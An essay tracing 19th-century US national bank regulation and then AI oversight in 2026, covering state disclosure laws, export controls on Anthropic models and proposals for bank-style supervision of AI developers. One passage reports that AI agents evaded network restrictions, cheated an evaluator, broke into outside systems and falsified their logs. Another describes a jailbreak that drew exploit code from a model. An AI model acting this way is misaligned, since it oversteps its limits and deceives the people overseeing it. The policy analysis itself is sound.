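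Clearinghouses, the associations through which a city's banks settled checks, provided some relief. A bank short of cash could pledge loans and bonds to the New York Clearing House and borrow up to 75% of their value in certificates at 6% interest. Other members accepted the certificates in place of cash, and all members shared the loss if the borrower failed. A bank with $100,000 of sound loans could settle $75,000 of debts to other members and save its greenbacks for depositors. Each clearinghouse helped only the banks in its own city.

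### Why banks could not issue more notes in a panic

Farmers needed extra currency in the spring, when they bought equipment, and again at harvest, and everyone wanted it during a panic. A national bank could not issue more notes until it had bought federal bonds and deposited them.

When bonds were expensive, a bank that tried to help by issuing more notes made things worse. If bonds with a face value of $100,000 cost $120,000, a bank that bought them received only $90,000 in notes under the 90% limit, which left it with $30,000 less to pay its customers.

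Congress removed the overall cap on national notes in 1875, but the supply still depended on the bond market. Weber's figures show that the number of notes in circulation began its long rise only after 1891, although the economy had been growing for decades. Xu and Yang mention that cash became so scarce in some places in the 1890s that people used the IOUs of firms and individuals as money.

Banks also chose to issue fewer notes than they could have. Before 1900 they had deposited only about 20 to 30% of eligible federal bonds as backing for notes. Calomiris and Mason find that opening a national bank just to issue notes would not have been profitable, and that new banks issued less than banks that were closing. Deposits had become more important to the business than notes.

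### How the risk moved to depositors

In Pennsylvania, notes fell from 40% of the average country bank's liabilities in 1862 to 26% in 1867, while deposits rose from 27% to 34%, according to Paddrik and colleagues. John Jay Knox, the former Comptroller, recalled that before the war noteholders had been the ones to run on banks. After the war, depositors had more reason to run, because the government did not guarantee their money and the Treasury stood ahead of them if a failed bank's bonds did not cover its notes.

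Kane explains in *The Romance And Tragedy Of Banking* that failure to redeem notes was the clearest legal ground for appointing a receiver. But an insolvent bank could usually still redeem a note, so in the early years officials arranged for someone to present one and for the bank to refuse it. Kane thinks the early Comptrollers were generally too cautious and that most of their mistakes were failures to act.

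A depositor in a failed bank could wait a long time for repayment. The Ocean National Bank of New York closed in December 1871, owing about $3.25 million. The receiver charged its shareholders 40% of the bank's $1 million of capital and collected $348,961. He was accused of selling some of the bank's securities too cheaply and of having a personal interest in the purchase, and a House committee investigated. Creditors eventually got all their money with interest, but the receivership did not end until April 1892. Holders of the bank's notes could redeem them at the Treasury without waiting for the receiver.

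### How reserves gathered in New York

The reserve rules also exposed depositors in one town to events in another. Country banks earned about 2% interest on the reserves they kept in larger cities. Much of the reserve money ended up in New York, whose banks lent heavily to people buying stocks. When country banks wanted their money back, New York banks had to find cash or call in those loans.

*Bank Networks and Systemic Risk* (Anderson, Paddrik and Wang, 2019), the published version of the 2016 paper, examines how far the federal law had created this arrangement, using records of which Pennsylvania banks kept money with which others in 1862 and 1867. It concludes that the law concentrated deposits in fewer cities and banks, so that a handful of banks became dangerous to the whole system.

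Some of the change in the data reflects how officials kept records. The share of Philadelphia banks' recorded deposits that went to New York rose from 64% to 100%. But in 1867 examiners listed a national bank's deposits by name only if they were with its approved reserve agents, which for a Philadelphia bank had to be in New York. Country banks kept about 30% of their recorded deposits in New York in both years.

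The New York banks' balance sheets are more convincing. Money owed to other banks rose from 13% to 19% of the average bank's liabilities. The banks prepared for withdrawals by doubling the share of their assets held in cash, from 19% to 38%.

The researchers then simulated crises on both networks, and their working paper describes the later one as "robust-yet-fragile." For example, suppose 100 country banks have equal deposits in one New York bank, which loses so much that it is $100,000 short. Each country bank loses $1,000 and survives. If the New York bank is $5 million short, each loses $50,000, the entire minimum capital of a small national bank, and all 100 are in trouble at once. If they had used many separate city banks, a loss of that size would have ruined fewer country banks.

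In the simulations, New York's larger cash holdings could absorb withdrawals by country banks, but a big loss in New York spread further than it would have in 1862. The American Economic Association's *Reshaping financial networks* (2019) gives the panic of 1907 as an example. The panic of 1893 fits less well, since it started with country banks and still forced New York banks to suspend payments. The simulations also do not show that the old system was safer overall. Banks across the country stopped redeeming notes in 1837, before Congress wrote any reserve rules.

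### Places without banks

The capital rules kept some weak banks from opening, but also many useful ones. National banks could not open branches, so a town that could not raise $50,000 had no national bank. In *How Important Are Banks for Development?*, Fulford (2015) located every national bank in 1870, 1880, 1890 and 1900 and compared counties that barely attracted a bank of the minimum size with counties that barely missed one. He estimated that gaining a bank raised a rural county's production per person by about 10%.

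Many national banks opened with exactly the minimum capital, which suggests that their founders would have preferred less. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Fulford adds that hundreds of small banks opened within two years after Congress lowered the minimum in 1900. Some of those openings may have had other causes, because the same law cut the tax on some notes and let banks issue notes up to the full value of their bonds.

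He also found that a new bank shifted rural counties toward farming, whereas Xu and Yang found that the towns they studied shifted toward manufacturing. In both cases, places without a new bank missed out on a benefit. The two results are compatible if banks helped each place do more of what it already did well.

The South had the fewest banks for its needs. Much of it was still at war with the Union when the first national banks opened, and it had little capital afterward. National banks also could not take land as security for new loans, so they were of limited use to farmers whose main asset was their land. Xu and Yang's maps show few national banks entering the Southeast even between 1875 and 1885.

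High capital minimums made existing banks somewhat safer by limiting competition, which led them to lend less and take fewer risks. In a preliminary draft of their study, Carlson and colleagues looked at towns whose population passed 6,000 in the 1880 census, the point at which the capital required to open a national bank doubled. A town that already had one national bank was about 36% less likely to gain another over the next ten years. The existing banks' loans and deposits grew 22 percentage points less than those of similar banks in towns below the line, and local manufacturing output grew 14 points less. But around the panic of 1893, the existing banks' failure rate was about one percentage point lower, a large difference when the average was 1.6%.

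Bank founders could avoid the federal minimum capital requirement by getting a state charter, and the draft shows that more of them did so where the minimum was higher. State banks could still lend despite the tax on their notes. A bank lending a farmer $500 could credit the money to his account, and he could pay his suppliers by check without the bank issuing any notes. As checks became more common, the right to issue notes mattered less, and by the late 1880s state banks were spreading again. Congress had stopped state banks from issuing notes, but a growing part of the country's money was once more outside federal supervision.

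### A better note in an unstable system

The federal system deserves most of the credit for making notes uniform, although this took until 1874 and required a clearing agency that Congress had not originally planned. The gain over the notes of 1860 was probably moderate in a normal year. People avoided a discount of 1 or 2% and the trouble of checking each bank, though no one has measured the value of avoiding that trouble well.

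Noteholders' safety improved more clearly. In 1861 people in Illinois lost about a third of the value of failed banks' notes, and after 1866 no one lost money on a failed bank's notes. Banks continued to fail, but the Treasury guaranteed their notes, so the improvement is weak evidence that examination made banks sound.

The banking system did not become stable. Runs moved from notes to deposits, and the supply of notes could not expand when people most needed cash. The reserve rules, which let banks count deposits at other banks as reserves, made a large shock in New York more dangerous. Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913 to deal with these problems, and stopped its member banks from counting such deposits. Federal Reserve notes circulated beside national bank notes for about twenty years. Weber argues in *Government and Private E-Money-Like Systems* that Congress introduced the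 new notes because it wanted a central bank that could lend in a panic, not because national bank notes were bad money.

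## How the United States oversees frontier AI developers at the end of 2026

A national bank in 1866 answered to one federal official, who chartered it, sent examiners into it and could sue to end its charter. No official has that role for OpenAI or Google, and Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. As of early December 2026, oversight of these companies comes from a California disclosure law, a voluntary federal testing program, their promises to the White House, and export controls that the Commerce Department has used against one of them.

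### State disclosure laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, the same figure as in the vetoed SB 1047, but most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A large developer must publish a document explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and then follow it. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It must report a serious safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

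The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold. The law mostly holds companies to standards they write themselves, so a company can lower its risk of a violation by promising less.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks. Neither state requires a developer to get approval before training or releasing a model. The European Union's AI Act goes further. It lets the European Commission demand information from the developers of the most capable models, evaluate the models itself, impose fines and have a model withdrawn from the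 market.

### An order that disclaimed licensing

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would apparently not qualify.

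The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model in development was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners," and help choose those partners. For example, a developer planning to give a covered model to selected banks and power companies on October 1 could give it to the government on September 1. If officials found something alarming, the order would not empower them to postpone the release.

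*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the classified criteria, and that the public will have no chance to comment on them. The founders of a national bank, by contrast, could read the capital requirement in the statute.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." This means only that officials cannot base a license on that section, although news reports have described the clause as a ban on licensing. Another clause preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws, and the Commerce Department used such an authority ten days later.

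### Eighteen days of export controls

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

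On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the company needed a license before it could share Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 with any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

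The letter did not restrict American users. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality as people logged in, so the company shut off both models for everyone.

Whether the danger justified the controls is disputed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including one from OpenAI and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the controls. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but its claim is specific enough for others to check. If this is right, the controls did little to hinder attackers, who could have used other models instead.

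Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

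Lutnick attached terms to this decision. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the restrictions if the company did not meet its commitments or circumstances changed.

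### The pressure on OpenAI

While those controls were still in force, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. A source said officials were concerned because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases.

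OpenAI complied and gave the initial preview to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (June 26, 2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, examined the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9.

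People involved disagree about whether OpenAI needed permission. A source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the administration had given the company its approval. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. But another source had told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" GPT-5.6.

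The official was probably right about the law, since neither the June order nor the request required OpenAI to wait. But Anthropic had lost the use of its best models overnight less than two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to worry that it might get a letter too if it refused a request.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. The test and the threshold are classified, as the order required. The framework itself is unclassified, but an official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

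OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, according to The Next Web. Companies that attended a White House meeting in early August agreed to the arrangement. But much of the industry still did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) adds that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for reviews they knew little about.

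Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. He also asks whether a developer that joins can still share its model with foreign governments. The label fits the events of June well, when two companies waited for officials before giving the public access. The label is harder to apply to the framework, because outsiders cannot tell what happens to a company that does not join.

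### An accord without enforcement

On September 29, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (SpaceX's AI business) met Trump at the White House. Their companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," promising internal controls, independent audits and reviews by a board committee at each company. Trump called these promises "morally binding," but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the administration announced no way to enforce them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

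The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and schedule for technical safety controls |
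| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet to check whether the company is keeping its promises |

The controls are meant to keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways," according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Duball reports that a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, set off the latest push for safety measures. OpenAI faces a class action over the breach.

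The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has acted, but they require little. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could sign a contract on December 31 and meet that deadline even if the auditor reported nothing for a year. The companies also choose their own auditors, while a national bank could not choose its examiner. No Chinese frontier developer, including DeepSeek, signed the accord.

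### What Congress is considering

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with five cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's duties increase with the size of the developer and include publishing details of each model, keeping a risk management framework, submitting to independent audits, reporting incidents and continuing to assess catastrophic risks.

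The proposal would cover companies according to how much they spend on AI research and development, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested. It would legally require the largest developers to undergo audits, which neither SB 53 nor the accord does. But the sponsors' summary includes no requirement to get permission before releasing a model. Trahan produced a revised version in November. Another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is still only an outline.

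Senators have discussed a stronger power, which would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. The company could challenge that decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on the draft, by the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The draft would also place a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The senators had not published a text by mid-September and were still negotiating how much power the government would have and who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing.

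If officials do nothing, a licensing requirement prevents a release, while a power to block releases lets it go ahead. Suppose a developer finishes a model in March and the responsible agency is too short of staff to examine it before June. If the model needs a license, the developer has to wait. If the agency can only block releases, the developer can launch in March unless officials find a problem and act first.

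The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform national standards to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations," and the Senate draft would override state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, either bill could preempt (displace with federal law) much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

Neither looks close to passing. In September Trump still opposed federal legislation, according to Duball, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said technology had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier House report on AI. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

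### Which parts of a license exist

| Part of a license | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | An export license, when Commerce demands one for a particular model | A general duty to ask before training or releasing a model |
| Conditions | State disclosure rules, and the terms Anthropic accepted in June | Federal safety standards that bind every developer |
| Inspection | Voluntary testing by CAISI, and auditors the companies hire | A federal right to examine a developer's models and records |
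| Withdrawal | Export controls, which Commerce can impose again | A law on when officials can stop Americans from using a model |

The government's ability to withdraw a model is therefore much better developed than its ability to inspect one. Anthropic had to obey Lutnick's letter as soon as it arrived. With national banks, by contrast, Congress made inspection easy but left the revocation of charters to the courts.

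Export controls are also an awkward substitute for a license because they depend on who receives a model. Anthropic had to shut down completely only because it could not tell American users from foreign ones. A developer that could verify citizenship might have kept serving Americans, however dangerous the model was. If a company let only its American staff use a model it had trained, it would export nothing, and the controls would give officials no obvious way to intervene.

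Anthropic now wants the rules written into "strong regulation" that applies equally to all frontier developers. It argues that people who defend computer networks need a durable and transparent process so they can count on access to powerful models.

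## The case for licensing AI developers and supervising them as banks are supervised

In June 2026 the Commerce Department could make Anthropic cut off two models, but no federal official had the right to inspect the company. Supporters of licensing want officials to be familiar with a developer before they have to decide whether to stop it. They argue that serious dangers can appear while a company is still training and testing a model, and that a company racing its competitors should not decide alone whether to continue.

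Events at OpenAI that summer support the case for supervising developers. *Who Can Say No?* recounts how AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, got around network restrictions during internal training and cybersecurity tests between May and July. The agents exchanged messages between runs meant to be separate, cheated an evaluator, and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face. Engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A license that applied only to releasing a model would not have covered these tests.

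### Licensing proposals since 2023

Proposals to license AI developers reached Congress in 2023. OpenAI's Sam Altman testified to a Senate committee in May, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a bipartisan framework for AI legislation in September. *Certified Safe* (2024) cites the framework and Altman's written answers to senators as examples of support for "approval regulation," under which a company cannot legally sell, or sometimes even develop, a product until a regulator has approved it based on safety experiments.

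Between the hearing and the framework, Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why frontier AI might need its own rules. A model can have dangerous abilities that its developer hasn't noticed, people can misuse it after release in ways that are hard to prevent, and its capabilities can spread quickly. They wanted safety standards, a way to enforce them, and registration and reporting requirements so that officials could see what companies were building. To enforce the standards, they considered both licenses and an authority that could punish violations. Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, although they noted that being listed as an author did not mean endorsing every claim in the paper.

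*Certified Safe* describes the licensing option in detail, based on the Federal Aviation Administration's process for certifying aircraft designs. A developer planning a training run above a large computing threshold would first need a "Training Authorization." To get one, the developer would have to describe the model, estimate how its capabilities would grow during training, and show that security was adequate. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of requirements for release and an experiment to test each one. The developer could release the model only after meeting every requirement.

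The proposal's historical example is a liquid strep medicine that an American company sold in 1937 after testing only its flavor, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to reject the drug. Congress extended the deadline to 180 days in 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects.

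Short deadlines are still a problem in proposals for AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which the federal testing office CAISI would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the office missed its deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on CAISI's staff and tools.

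Aviation also shows how much depends on who does the checking. *Certified Safe* notes that American commercial aviation had only two fatalities between 2010 and 2024. *Who Can Say No?* treats the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning, because the regulator had allowed Boeing to check its own aircraft. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, but the American figure excludes them because both happened abroad.

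One reason to add continuing supervision to a license is that AI developers keep modifying their models and finding new internal uses for them, whereas an approved aircraft design usually changes slowly.

### How supervision would work

Wills would start by having the law ban certain activities, such as training above a computing threshold, unless the developer submits to supervision. Suppose Congress sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and a company wants to train a model above it. The company accepts the conditions, receives a license and begins reporting regularly on its activities, safety measures and test results. In one report, it mentions that an unreleased model has started writing code for its successor.

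The supervisors can now use their information rights to request internal documents, interview employees at any level and observe meetings. In his essay on dedicated continuous supervision, Michael Bennett suggests that they would also want logs of the model's outputs and its written reasoning. They might test a version trained without the usual refusals, which shows more of what the model can do. He thinks they would rarely need the training algorithms, which are commercially very sensitive.

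As in banking, the supervisors would begin by examining how the company manages risk, and look into particular risks only when its answers seemed inadequate. Bennett says bank examiners ask, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" In this example, the company might answer that its agents keep a log of everything they do. The supervisors would then ask whether the agents could alter the log, since the agents at OpenAI falsified theirs.

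The supervisors start with informal guidance if they can. They might tell a developer how another company stores its logs where agents cannot reach them. Wills expects supervisors to spread good practices like this early, which would raise standards at the weakest companies before anyone had written detailed rules.

If the company ignores the advice, the supervisors can require the change. If tests then show that the model still gets around its restrictions, they can delay its release. Wills would reserve revocation of the license for extreme cases, which might include a company deliberately falsifying its reports.

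Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, would add stress tests. He proposes them in *AI Companies Need "Close Supervision"* (2026), a Financial Times article that Al Bayan published in Arabic. Each year the largest American banks must show that they could survive a severe recession under scenarios that the Federal Reserve sets. Hughes wants AI companies to show that their staff could override a system or shut it down if it took control of, for example, a power grid or a payment network. The companies would not see the scenario in advance, so they could not rehearse for it.

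Some of this supervision has begun voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, which he leads, to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models.

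*Who Can Say No?* supports this but argues that it leaves out what makes bank supervision work. A bank cannot stop paying a supervisor who disagrees with it. The supervisor can escalate through known steps, from a question to a warning to an order, and can ultimately act, for example by freezing a product or blocking a dividend. An evaluator without these advantages can report that a training run is dangerous but cannot stop it. The paper proposes paying evaluators from a pool funded by all the companies and letting them halt any action on a published list, including training runs above a threshold and the use of agents outside a closed test environment.

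### Why banking is the model

Only a few companies would need this kind of attention. Bennett reports that in 2014 the Federal Reserve had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), or 120 to 160 people in all. He counts three to six American companies at the AI frontier, and the Institute for Security and Technology puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. Five teams of the same size would need 75 to 100 people, and the companies could pay for them through fees, as financial firms usually do.

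Bennett puts the most weight on having a team of examiners follow one company for years and learn how its technology, managers and internal culture differ from those of other companies. He does not think the examiners have to sit in the company's offices. British regulators, unlike the Comptroller's office, tend not to station staff at large banks.

The pace of change is another reason to supervise AI developers this way. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in about four years, AI models went from struggling to write a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A law that listed the necessary safety tests at the start of that period would have missed much of what now matters. A bank's condition can also deteriorate between scheduled examinations, so its supervisors keep watching and adjust what they ask for.

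Companies also know far more about their products than any official does, and they can prepare for a predictable test. Michigan's bankers did this when they sent coin ahead of a visiting commissioner. Bennett argues that a supervisor who can ask for anything is harder to fool than one who receives the same report every quarter.

In his full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills recommends supervision only where no other kind of regulation can meet the goal, the goal matters more than the dangers of giving officials discretion, and supervision could succeed. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. The third is the hardest to establish, because it depends partly on whether examiners can measure an AI developer's safety.

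One reason for supervising banks does not carry over directly to AI developers. Conti-Brown and Vanatta's *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision* describes banks and the government as managing risk together. Bankers handle it from day to day, but the government cannot give up control of the risk that remains, because it backs the banks. No comparable guarantee covers AI models. Supporters of licensing can reply that the public would still bear most of the losses from an AI catastrophe, since no company could compensate everyone it harmed.

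### What the law of 1863 would add

None of these writers bases the case on the National Bank Act, and they rely mainly on modern supervision. Bennett uses recent Federal Reserve practice, and Hughes describes the agencies that place examiners inside banks today, including the Comptroller's office, which the Act created. *Who Can Say No?* uses an older example, the New York clearinghouse, which examined its members when rumors spread and expelled those that failed. In a podcast hosted by Aaron, the researcher Nathan Barnard recommends AI regulators organized like central banks. National banks come up only when Aaron lists periods of banking history.

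Following the Act would still improve their proposals. It listed most of the conditions for entry, and the Comptroller had to let a bank open if its founders met them and had a legitimate purpose. An AI law could likewise require protection against theft of a model's weights, a tested way to shut the model down and a named person responsible for each training run. Any company that met the conditions would get a license. Leaving more to officials' judgment would risk corruption like that in New York before 1838, when promoters bribed legislators for charters.

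The Comptroller could also examine a national bank in any state, whereas a Michigan commissioner had no authority over an Ohio bank whose notes reached Detroit. People across the country use the same AI models, so a national examiner would spare each state from investigating developers separately.

Finally, a national bank held a privilege that it could lose, and the law set out several steps before that happened:

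| Step | Supervised AI developer | National bank under the 1864 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Submits to supervision before training above the threshold | Meets conditions on capital, bonds and directors |
| Information | Regular reports, documents, interviews and meetings | Monthly and quarterly reports, and examiners who question staff under oath |
| Required changes | Fixes a weakness that supervisors have found | Adds bonds or money if its security falls short |
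| Restriction | Delays a release | Stops most new lending and dividends while its reserve is too low |
| Withdrawal | Loses its license in extreme cases | Loses its charter after the Comptroller proves a violation in court |

The restriction on lending applied automatically, whatever an official thought of the bank. Congress could write a similar rule for AI, requiring a developer whose agents broke into an outside system to suspend large training runs until supervisors had reviewed the incident. Officials would still decide when the review was complete, but the company would know in advance what would trigger a suspension.

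This part of the precedent supports the design of a license better than examination. Anyone could calculate whether a bank's reserve was too small, and national bank notes were safe mainly because the Treasury guaranteed them.

### The objection to discretion

Wills acknowledges that giving supervisors broad discretion can conflict with the rule of law. Supervisors might treat similar companies differently, block a useful product out of too much caution, or leave a company unsure how to comply. But he argues that discretion also lets officials start gently and oversee companies more lightly if they share information. He thinks careful design and good hiring can limit the dangers.

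Banking has not fully solved this problem. Tarullo (2026) observes that American banking agencies have made clear that supervisory guidance is not legally binding, but have not properly explained how supervision should fit with formal rules. An AI developer would face the same uncertainty. If a supervisor who could later delay the company's next model suggested storing logs differently, the company would probably treat the suggestion as an order.

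Supervisors can also use their discretion differently after an election. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a study of how officials supervise lenders for discrimination, found that examinations could lead to routine changes in companies' practices, though these did not eliminate discrimination. It warns that a new administration can use the same discretion for opposite ends. An AI supervisor might likewise be strict under one president and barely active under the next.

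Supporters can give a better reply than Wills does by pointing out that officials already have discretion over AI companies, and that in June 2026 they used it through a letter that took effect immediately. A licensing law could make arbitrary action harder by requiring written reasons, setting a time limit for any delay and letting the company appeal to a court. These rules would do less about an administration that decided not to supervise at all, although fixed triggers and a required number of examinations would help.

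In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that law should create the institutions that produce and apply rules, as well as the rules themselves. One of her examples, a registration system for frontier models, is a more modest starting point. It would give officials a reliable list of models before Congress decided how much power those officials should have.

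### Capture, and supervisors who do not act

Bennett concedes that supervision is more likely than ordinary regulation to lead to regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the interests of the companies they oversee. An examiner may hope for a much better-paid job at the company, or may adopt its point of view after years of working with its staff. Outsiders may not notice that supervisors have become too lenient, because supervisors promise to keep business secrets.

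Wills suggests several remedies, which Bennett would borrow for AI:

- moving examiners to a different company at least every five years
- making them wait several years before taking a job at a company they supervised
- examining the same issue at several companies at once
- having other organizations review the supervisors' work
- dividing supervision among overlapping agencies

Some of these measures have drawbacks. Hughes reports that the Comptroller's office limits a chief examiner to five years at one bank, and he would set the limit at three for AI because the technology changes so quickly. If an examiner needs a year to understand a company, shortening the term from five years to three cuts the period of well-informed work from four years to two. Overlapping agencies would also be more complicated than the 1863 arrangement, in which one federal office examined each national bank.

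Pay is harder to fix. Wills admits that governments are often unwilling to match industry salaries, but thinks some talented people would accept lower pay for the chance to serve the public and make important decisions. That seems plausible for a team of 100, but would be less reassuring if the best examiners regularly left after two years, even if they had to wait before joining a company they had supervised.

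Giving supervisors access to a model also creates a security risk, since anyone who wanted to steal the model could target them. Bennett proposes that supervisors study the model at the company's offices, so that the government never holds a copy of the weights.

Even an honest, well-informed supervisor can fail to act. Hughes says bank supervisors have sometimes identified dangers without doing anything effective about them. *Who Can Say No?* gives the example of Credit Suisse, whose Swiss supervisor expressed concerns for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Kane made a similar complaint about the early Comptrollers.

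*Who Can Say No?* therefore calls for a named person outside the chief executive's control to have the power to stop a developer, and for proof that the stop works. The developer would have to show that someone had used the stop or tested it under independent observation, or admit that nobody had. A test could reveal a technical failure before an emergency, but it could not show whether the named person would be willing to halt a profitable model while the evidence of danger was still uncertain.

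## The case against licensing AI developers

Companies that want to obey the law would apply for an AI license, but criminals and foreign laboratories would not. Opponents therefore argue that the leading companies could use a license to keep competitors out, and that anyone who failed to get one could still download a powerful model or use a foreign one.

These objections can both be true. If a license binds American startups but not Chinese laboratories or hackers, it could stifle competition and still be ineffective.

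*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, a June 2023 essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan in AI as Normal Technology, made both objections when licensing was only a proposal. In 2026, Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* described American policy as "essentially a licensing regime," and AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* called it an "ad hoc" one. Opponents can now cite how officials have used that power as well as how they might use it.

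### Who would hold the licenses

As chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, Tom Wheeler ran one of the country's largest licensing programs, with more than three million licenses to use radio frequencies. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he calls a license "an act of exclusion." Officials originally expected broadcasters to promote competition and a diversity of voices in return for their licenses. Wheeler writes that the industry gradually got these duties weakened or removed but kept the protection from rivals.

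The comparison with radio is imperfect because two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so officials have to reject some applicants, while two AI developers can train models at the same time. If AI licenses, like national bank charters, were open to every company that met published conditions, they would exclude fewer competitors than broadcasting licenses do.

The small number of AI developers is a more serious problem. At the end of 1864, 683 banks held national charters, while Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American companies at the AI frontier. A bank that persuaded the Comptroller to relax a rule would have shared the benefit with hundreds of others, so it had little reason to spend much on lobbying. One of five AI companies would get a large part of the benefit, so it would have more reason to lobby. The AI regulator would also depend on these few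 companies for much of its technical knowledge.

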